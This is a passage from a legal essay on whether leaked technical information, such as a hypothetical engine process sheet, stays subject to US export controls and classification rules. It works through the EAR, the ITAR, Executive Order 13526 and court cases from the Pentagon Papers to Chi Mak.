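Even if the sheet is now outside the EAR, the person who released it may have exported it illegally. A licence requirement applies at the time of the export, and a later change in the information's status does not make an unlicensed export lawful. If the employee emailed the sheet to a foreign buyer on Sunday without a required licence and posted it on Monday, Sunday's email is still a violation. A foreign hacker who takes controlled technology from a company's database and publishes it a week later has also committed a violation,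 because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the taking as a release that needs permission.

The upload is harder to classify. In its 2016 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told a scientist who wanted to send a paper to a foreign publisher that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". It also told a researcher at a government-owned laboratory that he might need a licence to share unpublished results with foreigners, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public". Taken at face value, these answers mean that nobody needs a licence to post technology straight to a public website. The employee would have broken his contract and perhaps trade secret law, but not the EAR.

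BIS could resist this conclusion because it warned in the older guidance that it would consider materially different facts separately. The scientist was publishing her own work, and an employee who exposes his company's secret process is arguably a different case. The government could also rely on BIS's *Part 764*, which forbids any action taken with intent to evade the EAR. If the employee told a buyer abroad when to look and then put the sheet on an obscure page for ten minutes, the government could argue that he was simply sending it to the buyer, and that posting it this way did not make it available to the public.

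If he posted it on a busy forum because he was angry with his manager, that argument would be much weaker. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A court would probably want clearer language before imposing these penalties for a kind of publication that BIS's guidance seems to permit.

### General Prohibition Ten

An illegal export can create duties for people who had no part in it. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, finance, transfer or otherwise service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so avoiding questions does not always protect people from liability. BIS still relies on this prohibition. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists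 new guidance on how it applies to Chinese AI chips.

The prohibition fits goods better than information. An illegally exported machine is a single object, and everyone who handles it can be told to stop. A file may have thousands of copies, including the original, which never left the company's server. If "the item" means the technology in every copy, the engine company might violate the rule by storing its own sheet after Sunday's email. BIS almost certainly does not intend that result, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

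It is also unclear whether the prohibition continues after the sheet becomes public. As of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* limits General Prohibition Ten to "any item subject to the EAR". A published sheet is not subject to the EAR, so this provision no longer applies to it. But a companion provision, section 764.2(e), has wider wording. It covers items that someone has exported, is exporting or is about to export, and also any item "that is otherwise subject to the EAR". A prosecutor could read these as two separate groups. The sheet would then stay in the first group even after publication, because someone had already exported it. Mirror operators and newspaper editors who knew about Sunday's email would be at risk of prosecution.

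The prosecutor could point to the statute behind the regulation, *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, which has almost the same structure. It covers items exported or to be exported from the United States as well as items "otherwise subject to" the EAR. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also had this structure, so it is not a recent drafting slip.

There are better reasons to think that neither provision covers published information. The word "otherwise" suggests that the exported items in the first group are themselves subject to the EAR. BIS has also treated the provisions as equivalent. Its *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a section on goods that may have reached Libya illegally, described section 764.2(e) as a ban on dealing in "any item subject to the EAR" and General Prohibition Ten as a restatement of that ban. BIS's *Part 734* says that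 items outside the EAR "are not affected by these regulations". The prosecutor's reading would also have awkward results, since a librarian who had heard how the newspaper got the sheet could not safely lend out that day's issue.

When BIS wants to regulate dealings in items outside the EAR, it says so expressly. General Prohibition Seven restricts what "U.S. persons" may do to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence bodies, including transferring "items not subject to the EAR". An American would therefore need a licence to send the published sheet to engineers he knows are building missiles in one of the listed countries. The restriction depends on what he knows about the recipient, so it applies even though the sheet is published. Section 764.2(e) has no similar wording, which is further evidence that it does not cover items outside the EAR.

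Publication on Monday does not excuse someone who used the sheet on Sunday night knowing that it had been emailed illegally. But the same use can be a serious offence on Sunday and lawful on Monday, which gives anyone holding illegally exported technology a reason to want it published. BIS may be able to address this incentive without new legislation, because Part 734 sets out how much of its legal authority BIS has chosen to use, not the limits of that authority. It could try a rule aimed at people who know of the original violation, as the State Department did in 2015, though it would face the same objections.

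### Where publication is not enough

The EAR already attach extra conditions to one kind of published material, encryption software. Under section 734.7(b), it stays subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code (the form that a computer runs) whose corresponding source code meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). For code that uses non-standard cryptography, those criteria include emailing BIS and the National Security Agency the source code's location, or sending them a copy.

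A developer who wants to publish can send that email in a few minutes, but a thief is unlikely to do so. A stolen program of this kind could therefore be copied widely online and still be subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also says that a printed book of encryption source code is not itself subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form can be. Publication ends control only because BIS decided that it should, and BIS set conditions for encryption that it did not set for a process sheet.

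The other exception, from 2020, keeps files for making guns subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are in a form ready for a 3D printer or similar machine.

### Definitions elsewhere

The European Union uses much the same wording as BIS. Annex I of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation treats technology and software as "in the public domain" if they have been made available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright restrictions do not count. The United Kingdom's Export Control Order 2008 has a similar test, which disregards restrictions arising "solely" from copyright. Neither definition mentions the consent of the owner or of a government.

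Small differences between the definitions could still matter after a leak. The British word "solely" gives an owner some basis for arguing that a duty of confidence counts as a restriction. The British test also depends on whether the information is available, while the American and EU definitions depend on whether it has been made available. If moderators took the sheet down before anyone copied it, it might be controlled again for a British exporter. An American exporter could argue that the sheet had already been public, but she would have trouble proving it without a copy.

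American rules on nuclear technology, in part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, exempt publicly available information, defined as information generally accessible to the public without restriction. A second exemption covers technology already published or prepared for publication. Here too, the test does not depend on who released the information. The exemptions matter mainly for civilian reactor technology, because separate secrecy laws protect weapons designs.

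China may take a narrower approach. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Developers and authors ordinarily choose to publish in these ways. A stolen file posted on a forum may not count as an open-source release, so a Chinese company might still need permission to export something that anyone can download.

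### The engine sheet under the EAR

Suppose now that the sheet falls under ECCN 9E003, the gas-turbine entry. It is unclassified, and anyone can download it from the forum without accepting any terms. On the better reading, the sheet counts as published on Monday, two days before newspaper publication could have removed a military sheet from ITAR control. It is doubtful whether the employee violated the EAR by posting it, though his employer can still act against him.

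On Tuesday, the mirror operators are copying information that the EAR no longer cover. On Wednesday, the newspaper's editors have an additional protection that does not depend on what happened on the forum, because the Bureau of Industry and Security separately excludes printed newspapers and periodicals from the EAR.

On Thursday the engineer abroad can download the sheet without a licence and use it in his own designs. The rule that even a small amount of American technology keeps a foreign design under control does not apply, because it covers technology controlled by ECCN 9E003, and the sheet no longer is. If a friend at the company then gives him an unpublished temperature for one of the steps, that temperature is controlled technology, and a design that uses it could be subject to the EAR, however little the temperature contributes.

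By Friday the compliance officer may email the sheet to the supplier in Germany. She can use the company's own copy if its content matches the public version, because the exclusion applies to the technology rather than to a particular file. She cannot explain why one of the heating steps takes so long unless that explanation is also public, because she would be releasing further technology. If the company has since redesigned the part, technology specific to the new design is also separate, because BIS treats a modified design as a new item with its own technology.

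She should first save evidence that the sheet was on an open page, in case the moderators delete it. If she is worried about the argument that the company's restrictions survive, she can ask BIS for help. But she should not expect its classifications or advisory opinions to settle the matter, because exporters may not rely on them as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR. Applying for a licence would be slower but safer.

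The company should also find out what the employee did before Monday. If he emailed the sheet abroad on Sunday, the later posting does not excuse him, and the company has to decide whether to report the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security strongly encourages companies to disclose their own possible violations and treats disclosure as a mitigating factor. For a significant violation, it expects a brief notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days of that notice.

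## The view that only the government can end secrecy

The process sheet has so far been unclassified. If the government had classified it, neither the forum post nor the newspaper would have declassified it. Under section 1.1(c) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), classified information does not automatically lose its classification when someone discloses the same or similar information without authorization.

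No later order had replaced this order by August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still named it as the source of the classification rules. The sentence about leaks had already appeared in a 1995 order and in a 2003 order from President George W. Bush's White House.

The order rules out only automatic declassification, so officials may still choose to declassify a leaked document. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), this power belongs to the agency that classified the information, and within it to the official who made the original decision, that official's successor or supervisor, and anyone with a written delegation. They must declassify information once it no longer meets the standards for classification, one of which is that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be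 expected to damage national security. An engineer could argue that a sheet every foreign engine maker has read fails this test. He may well be right, but the sheet stays classified until an official declassifies it, and the order gives him no right he could enforce in court.

An official with authority to declassify documents can end their legal secrecy even if they act carelessly. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a former official's warning that Bill Pulte could declassify a lot if he did not care about ruining cyber exploits, endangering foreign relationships or getting people killed. A leaker has no such authority, so a classified document they posted would stay classified even if they had first removed every dangerous detail.

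### Nuclear secrets and controlled unclassified information

According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), nuclear weapons information is classified as "Restricted Data" under its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the Department has authority over such data across the whole government. An executive order cannot override the Act. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, commissioned or controls, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information produced privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data.

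The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* has nearly the same leak rule as the executive order, but adds that a senior Energy Department official will consider declassifying the information if a disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". This is a sensible compromise, because a leak can prompt a review without itself changing the data's status. But declassifying a leaked design confirms to every reader that the design is real, so the official may keep it classified even when there is little else left to protect.

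Under both systems, information can spread too far to be classified or reclassified. The Energy Department's classification director may classify new information in a subject area that the government has already declassified, but not if the information is widely disseminated in the open literature. Under the executive order, an agency can reclassify information it has declassified and officially released only if, among other conditions, it can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Neither limit applies to leaked information that is already classified, even if it cannot be recovered.

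A third set of rules covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not classified but must still be protected under another law, regulation or government-wide policy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an authorized public release ends control over this information, but an unauthorized disclosure does not. Agencies also may not lift the control to conceal a leak or help someone avoid accountability for it. This rule is evidently meant to stop an official responsible for a leak from claiming afterwards that the information never needed protection.

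This information is unclassified, so a leaked file containing it can count as published under the EAR, even though a defense contractor might breach its contract by sharing its own copy.

### Reasons for keeping a leaked secret

Officials most often argue that official confirmation adds information to a leak. In *Hoch v. CIA* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes over government records, quoted its earlier explanation that acknowledgment of a widely reported fact "might well be new information that could cause damage". An engineer who finds the process sheet on a forum does not know whether it is genuine, a hoax or a version planted with altered temperatures to mislead him. Testing it could ruin expensive parts. If the manufacturer confirms that the sheet is real, he can skip much of that testing.

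For the same reason, the regulations on Restricted Data forbid anyone with access to it from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification of anything in the open literature. The ban has to cover false reports as well as true ones, because if insiders corrected every false report and stayed silent about the true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones.

Harm can also continue after a leak, as government lawyers argued about republication in the 2016 case described earlier. An intelligence agency also worries about its future sources. In *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990), the D.C. Circuit relied on a Supreme Court ruling that sources need an assurance of confidentiality "that is as absolute as possible". Someone deciding whether to spy for the CIA may look at how it treated an earlier agent after a newspaper printed his name. On this argument, the agency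 has reason to stay silent even when the leaked fact itself no longer matters.

Finally, leakers should not be able to declassify information. The order gives that power to a short list of officials, and if a leak also declassified information, anyone with access to a secret would have the power too. Under the order, even senior officials leaving an agency may not have information declassified so that they can take it with them.

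These reasons do not all support the same restrictions. The risk of confirming a leak justifies silence from people whose statements would be taken as confirmation, but it hardly explains why a clerk should not read a leaked document at home. The concern about leakers justifies denying them any benefit from the leak, but it less clearly justifies burdening colleagues who were not involved.

### The WikiLeaks cables

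In late 2010 WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing classified American diplomatic cables. Kalish (2010) reported that the general counsel's office at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent agencies a memo about the cables on 3 December. OMB's *Notice to Employees and Contractors Concerning Safeguarding of Classified Information* (2010), a model for agencies to send to their staff, quoted section 1.1(c) and stated that the documents remained classified wherever they appeared.

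Without their agency's authorization, employees and contractors were not allowed to open documents with classification markings on any computer, including their own, while using it to reach the government's unclassified systems. The stated concern was that classified files would end up on those systems. Anyone who thought they had downloaded such a document by accident was to contact their security office. Employees and contractors could still read news reports that discussed the cables.

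*The Hindu* compared the instruction to shutting the barn door after the horse had left. Some agencies went further than the notice required. The Center for Effective Government's *In WikiLeaks' Wake, Administration Tightens Information Security* reports that the Air Force blocked websites that had published the documents, including the *New York Times* site. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Response to Wikileaks Said to Cause More Damage*, an official at the Department of Homeland Security described messages suggesting that staff would commit a security violation by opening a cable even on their own computers. The official complained about not being allowed to read cables that their grandmother could read.

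The same official made a more serious argument about diplomacy. Foreign officials would read the cables and reasonably assume their American counterparts had too. An American who had not read them would seem arrogant, negligent or too unimportant to have been told. The notice did allow agencies to authorize access, so ambassadors could still read the cables before meetings. But junior analysts were less likely to get permission, and good analysis often depends on someone noticing a connection outside their own subject.

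The confirmation argument was also fairly weak. The notice referred to the "disclosure of U.S. Government documents by WikiLeaks", which confirmed that at least many of the cables were real. It did not authenticate any particular cable, so silence about individual cables could still help if somebody mixed forgeries into the collection. The concern about computer systems was easier to defend, since security staff cannot easily tell whether a classified file on an ordinary network came from a website or from a new leak.

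### Neither confirm nor deny

When someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, even admitting that the records exist can reveal a secret. The executive order therefore lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has them, if their existence is classified. Lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine under cover of a mining venture by Howard Hughes. Newspapers exposed the project the next year. When asked for records of its efforts to stop the coverage, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any.

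A requester can defeat this response by showing that the government has already acknowledged the information. The D.C. Circuit (2016) called its test for this "quite strict". It has three requirements:

1. The information requested must be as specific as the information previously released.
2. It must match that information.
3. It must already be public through an official and documented disclosure.

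Suppose the Air Force has announced that it heat-treats an engine part. A request for the temperature fails the first requirement, because the announcement did not give one. If the Air Force then publishes the temperature for an early version of the part, a request about the current version fails the second. If a newspaper prints the current temperature from a leaked copy of the process sheet, the request is as specific as the leak and matches it, but it fails the third requirement, which a leak alone can never meet.

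*Fitzgibbon* is one of the leading cases on official acknowledgment. In 1974, the historian Alan Fitzgibbon asked the CIA and FBI for their records on Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile who had criticized the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo and disappeared in New York in 1956. Some of the records that the CIA did not release in full showed the location of a CIA station abroad that a congressional committee had named in a 1975 report. The trial judge ordered the CIA to release the location. The CIA objected that a committee's disclosure was different from its own, and that the report covered a later period than the records did. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the agencies. The objection about dates has some force, since a station that was open in one year may not have existed several years earlier.

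Requesters occasionally win. In *Wolf v. CIA* (D.C. Circuit, 2007), a researcher wanted records about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose murder in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny having any. But its director had discussed such records at a congressional hearing in 1948, and the court held that his testimony met the test for official acknowledgment of the records he discussed.

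The test applies even when few people doubt that a leaked document is genuine. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the State Department for 23 cables that WikiLeaks had already published. The Department withheld twelve and released eleven with passages blacked out, and a federal judge upheld its decision in 2012. Readers could compare the eleven released cables with the leaked versions to see which passages the Department considered sensitive.

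### Valerie Wilson's dates of service

The Second Circuit's *Wilson v. CIA* (2009) concerned Valerie Plame Wilson, an author who had once promised to keep secrets. In July 2003 a newspaper columnist revealed that Wilson, then a covert officer, worked for the CIA. The CIA eventually acknowledged her service from 1 January 2002 onwards, partly to help prosecutors in a related criminal case, but refused to acknowledge any earlier service.

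In February 2006, after she had resigned, the CIA's retirement office sent her a letter listing all her dates of service. It was on CIA letterhead, had no classification markings and came by ordinary first-class mail, which agencies may not use for classified information. She gave the letter to a congressman, who published it in the Congressional Record. The CIA still refused to let her discuss the earlier years in her memoir. By her account, its own review staff thought the refusal would lead to an "absurd and ludicrous result".

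The former agent lost her case. The court accepted that the CIA appeared to have been negligent, but the agency had sent the letter only to her, and she was authorized to receive the information. She had made it public herself, and the court held that a former agent cannot use her own unauthorized disclosure to challenge continued classification. She also argued that the press had already covered her career, but according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2009), the court replied that she had signed away her right to disclose classified information.

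The judges followed the rule in their own opinion, explaining in a footnote that their references to her "possible" service before 2002 are hypothetical and neither confirm nor deny anything. Judge Robert Katzmann agreed with the result but criticised the CIA's position in the litigation for ignoring reality. The trial judge had been less troubled, writing that the CIA need not officially acknowledge "what those in the public may think they know", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Info in Plame Case is Classified, Judge Rules*.

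### A secret prison that everyone had read about

In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to provide evidence about his treatment for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had found that the CIA had held him at a secret site in Poland, and newspapers had reported it for years, but the CIA had never said which countries hosted its sites.

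Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, accepted that the privilege can cover information that is already public. Because the contractors had worked for the CIA, their confirmation would be much like confirmation by the CIA itself. Foreign intelligence services cooperate on the understanding that the CIA will keep the relationship secret, and they might stop if it did not. The Court ordered Zubaydah's request dismissed.

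Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He wrote that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens", and thought dismissal would spare the government some embarrassment without protecting any secret. Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that the location deserved protection, but would have let the contractors give evidence about Zubaydah's treatment without revealing where it took place.

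Gorsuch's objection is strong against the claim that confirmation would give an enemy useful information. It doesn't fully answer the argument about trust, because a foreign service could resent the CIA for confirming a fact that everyone already believed. But if a partner's expectations are enough to justify secrecy, the government could withhold evidence however widely known it became, even evidence about torture.

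### Whether the rule treats the public as ignorant

The Federation of American Scientists made the general criticism that officials should not pretend that something anyone in the world can discover is still a secret. The government could reply that the rule governs what officials may say and how they must handle documents, and makes no claim about what people know. Similarly, a doctor can refuse to discuss a patient whose illness has been reported in the newspapers without pretending that the illness is still a secret.

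This reply is a good defense of requiring silence but a weaker defense of restricting what people read. The doctor can still read the newspaper, and doing so would probably help her treat the patient. Letting an analyst read a published cable at home does little harm, and keeping her ignorant of it may do considerably more.

The criticism is also stronger when the information should never have been classified. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of the law or prevent embarrassment, but those same officials usually decide whether they have broken this rule. Lauren Harper (2026) noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, and 49 million further decisions that applied existing classifications to new documents.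 With so many decisions, some leaked documents will contain nothing harmful. The leak rule keeps those documents secret too until somebody reviews them.

### Who has to obey

Authorized access to classified material requires a clearance, a need for the information and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The White House order provides sanctions, including reprimand, suspension, dismissal and loss of access, for government officers and employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. It has none for a member of the public who finds a document online.

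Secrecy agreements can last a lifetime. Valerie Wilson's agreement applied during her employment "and at all times thereafter", and required her to submit even fiction for review if it mentioned intelligence activities. The government could therefore bar her from publishing dates that any journalist could copy from the Congressional Record.

*42 USC 2277* makes it a crime for current and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees to knowingly disclose Restricted Data to unauthorized people. It also covers anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data. A separate section of the Atomic Energy Act applies to anyone who passes on such data intending to harm the United States or help another country. Whether the government can stop or punish outsiders who publish classified information is mostly a question about press freedom, which a magazine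 article on the hydrogen bomb raised in 1979.

### What "unclassified" does in the export rules

Classified technology cannot count as published, so a classified process posted on a public forum remains subject to the EAR if the EAR covered it in the first place. Often the EAR did not, because the State Department's Munitions List has a category for classified articles and related technical data that do not appear elsewhere on the list. Classification alone could therefore move a process for an otherwise civilian engine from the Commerce Department's jurisdiction to the State Department's.

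The ITAR's definition of public domain does not contain the word "unclassified". Read literally, it would release a classified process from the ITAR once a newspaper sold at newsstands had printed it, just as it would an unclassified one. A court would probably resist a reading that conflicts so much with the executive order. Even if a court accepted it, people with clearances would gain little, because they would still have the duties that classification itself imposes.

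### The engine sheet if it were classified

The government could not classify the sheet if the company had developed the process for its own purposes and the government had no control over it. Suppose instead that the company wrote the sheet under an Air Force contract, and the Air Force classified it as secret. When the employee posts it on Monday, he breaks his nondisclosure agreement and risks prosecution. The sheet is still classified, so his colleagues should not open the post on the office's unclassified network or join the forum discussion, even to say that one of the temperatures is wrong.

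The people who copy the sheet to mirror sites on Tuesday have signed nothing, and the executive order has no sanctions for them. But if one of them holds a clearance, he has to treat the file as classified. On Wednesday, the newspaper's readers can study the sheet. Under the approach of the 2010 notice, the company's cleared staff may read an article that describes the process, but if the newspaper reproduces the whole sheet with its markings, they should ask their security office before opening that page online at work.

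By Thursday, the engineer abroad has the sheet but cannot be sure it is genuine. When a reporter calls to ask whether it is real, the company should decline to comment, so that it does not help the engineer find out.

On Friday the compliance officer may not send the sheet to the supplier in Germany, because it is still classified. If it had been unclassified, she could have sent it once the newspaper had printed it. She also should not forward the newspaper page with a note saying that it shows the process he asked about, because the note would confirm that the page is accurate. If he needs the sheet for his work, the company has to ask the government for permission to share classified information with a foreign firm. Until the government grants it, the original stays in approved storage.

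She can also try to have the sheet declassified. The order encourages authorized holders to challenge a classification they believe in good faith is improper, and forbids retaliation against them. If the Air Force refuses, she can appeal to an interagency panel. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, and more than half had reached it because an agency missed a deadline.

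## Whether people who receive and pass on leaked material can be stopped or punished

Unlike the employee who posted the engine sheet, the mirror operators and the newspaper's editors never promised anyone to keep it secret. Whether they can be legally stopped or punished depends on which view of leaks applies. Even if the material stays controlled after the leak, the government needs a law it can enforce against people who never agreed to secrecy.

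Any such law has to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are much more suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance ("prior restraints") than of punishment afterwards.

### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* published parts of a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it and given it to the press. The government asked the courts to stop the newspapers, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its unsigned opinion in *New York Times v. United States*, a few paragraphs long, held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

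The justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would directly and immediately cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage. He still voted against the injunction, partly because Congress had not authorized one and partly because publication had begun and many unauthorized people already had access to the documents.

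White's practical point helps anyone who passes on a file that is already widespread, but only against an injunction. He did not suggest that the leak had declassified the study, and he warned the newspapers that prosecutors could still charge them. Under section 793(e) of the Espionage Act, a person with unauthorized possession of a national defense document commits a crime by willfully keeping it or passing it to someone not entitled to it. Section 798 forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. White said he would have "no difficulty in sustaining convictions" under these sections on facts that did not justify an injunction.

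William Douglas disagreed. Section 793(e) uses "communicates" where several neighbouring sections use "publishes", so he concluded that Congress had not meant it to cover the press. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. The government prosecuted Ellsberg, unsuccessfully, but did not prosecute the newspapers.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, the government did get an injunction against *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had used published material and interviews, rather than a leak, to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. On 27 February 1979, the magazine's managing editor sent Morland's article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined,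 and the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). He concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. Some of the rest was public, but he thought that recognising what mattered and putting it together had taken skill. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb at the time.

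The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers decision. Warren answered that those papers were historical, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment in that case, and that a specific statute applied to the magazine. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government seek an injunction. Warren added that he would have granted the order even without the statute.

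Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. Unless someone estimates how likely the worse outcome is, this argument would let almost any frightening prediction outweigh a magazine's right to publish. Warren believed this was the first American injunction of its kind. He offered the parties mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, but they did not agree to it.

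In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports and left them on the public shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the concepts in question. In the second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren held that the mistake had not moved the reports into the public domain "from a legal point of view". He followed an appeals court that had required official disclosure because readers trust an official's statement more than a rumour. The Supreme Court later gave much the same reason in *Zubaydah*.

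That reasoning fits the facts badly, because these were official reports in a library open to the public. Warren had a stronger argument that nobody had shown the injunction to be useless. The laboratory had removed the reports as soon as it discovered the error, and he could not tell whether a foreign scientist or spy had seen them. The newspaper and magazine articles the defendants cited were vague and speculative, whereas Morland's was detailed and accurate.

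The order failed that September. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case, wrote a long letter to a senator containing much of the same information and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily in the magazine's city, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

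The injunction had covered the magazine, its editors and Morland, but Hansen and the *Press Connection* were not parties to the case. Once they had published the letter, the injunction no longer served a useful purpose. But neither a private letter nor the dropping of a lawsuit declassifies information, so Energy Department employees still could not tell outsiders whether the letter was correct. The appeal ended without a ruling on Warren's reasoning, so his decision is a weak precedent for later injunctions.

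### What "willfully" requires

Since an injunction usually comes too late, the threat of prosecution matters more. To convict someone under the Arms Export Control Act, the statute that authorizes the ITAR, the government must prove that the person willfully exported, or tried to export, an item on the Munitions List without a licence. Courts have described a willful act as one done voluntarily and intentionally, with the purpose of violating a known legal duty. The defendant need not have read the regulations, but must have known that the conduct was illegal.

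Failure to prove what the defendant knew can defeat a prosecution even when the item was controlled. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly* (2009) describes how the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed a conviction over a riflescope. The scope was on the Munitions List only if its maker had built it to military specifications, and the government had not proved that the defendant knew this.

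Someone who reposts a leaked drawing may be in a similar position. He may not know that the part is military, that the drawing is controlled or that the original posting was unauthorized. Prosecutors would look for signs that he did know, such as export warnings on the page, a message from the manufacturer or efforts to hide what he was doing. The offence that the State Department proposed in 2015 and then abandoned would have required knowledge that the release was unauthorized. Willfulness requires knowledge that passing the data on is illegal, which a person could lack even if he knew the file was stolen, because he sincerely believed that the theft had made it public.

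### Manuals the government had released

George Posey sold technical data about aircraft to contractors in the United States and abroad. The data was unclassified, and he generally got it from the government through Freedom of Information Act requests. In 1987, investigators caught an associate of his at an airport with military manuals bound for South Africa by way of Argentina. The charges, described in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Posey* (1989), treated public availability in three different ways.

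One count under the Arms Export Control Act concerned the manuals for South Africa. A former Defense Department official testified that the Department regarded material released under the Freedom of Information Act as in the public domain. The trial judge told the lawyers privately that he had "real problems" with the charge, and the government asked him to dismiss it. A second arms export count concerned a design handbook that Posey had sent to Argentina. The judge told the jury not to convict if the handbook was in the public domain. The jury convicted, so it evidently decided the handbook was not in the public domain.

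Public availability was no defense to the other two counts. The anti-apartheid law then in force banned exporting Munitions List items to South Africa even if they were publicly available. On the conspiracy count, the government had to prove an illegal agreement, an act to carry it out and the required intent, but not that the exported items were outside the public domain. Two people who agree to smuggle a published drawing abroad, mistakenly thinking it is still controlled, could therefore be guilty of conspiracy even if either could have sent it lawfully.

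Posey also argued that the First Amendment protects the export of anything already public. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument, quoting an earlier case's statement that public availability in the United States "is not a defense recognized by the Constitution". The court reasoned that data can be harmless or useful at home and dangerous abroad. If the government could restrict exports only of secret data, it would have to remove dangerous data from American libraries to prevent its export.

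The court's reasoning fits manuals held in a US library better than manuals posted online. Someone who posts a manual on the internet has already made it available to readers abroad, so later emailing it to a foreigner adds much less than carrying a paper copy abroad did in 1987. Still, *Posey* makes it hard to argue that the Constitution requires an exclusion for public information. Regulators chose to create the exclusions in the ITAR and the EAR, and Congress can override them, as it did for South Africa. The government had released the manuals in *Posey* on purpose, so it was not a leak case.

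### An engineer's encrypted disk

Chi Mak was a senior engineer at a California company that makes electrical systems for Navy ships and submarines. In October 2005 federal agents arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport before they boarded a flight to Hong Kong. They were carrying a disk in their luggage with encrypted files that Mak had supplied, including a document on quieter propulsion for warships and submarines. Mak had written that document and a second one that agents found, on power switches.

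Before the trial, prosecutors tried to keep the jury from hearing the defendant's public-domain defense. They argued that the public-domain exception did not apply because China was under an arms embargo. The ITAR withdraw most exemptions for embargoed countries, and prosecutors wanted to treat the exclusion for public information as one of those exemptions. A post on Export Law Blog pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a university could commit a crime by teaching ordinary engineering to Chinese students, since the rule excluding general principles works in the same way. The prosecutors also cited *Posey*, but the passage they needed concerned the anti-apartheid law.

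The trial judge did not put the government's theory to the jury. He told the jurors to accept that the documents contained information needed to design or make military items, which the law does not let courts review. But he also told them that the documents were not technical data if everything in them was in the public domain, and that the government had to prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. The jury convicted Mak on both documents, on conspiracy and on two other charges, and the judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison. One article said the verdict meant that even public data needs a licence for export to China. A lawyer who had advised the defense replied on Export Law Blog that this was "simply wrong", and the jury instructions support him.

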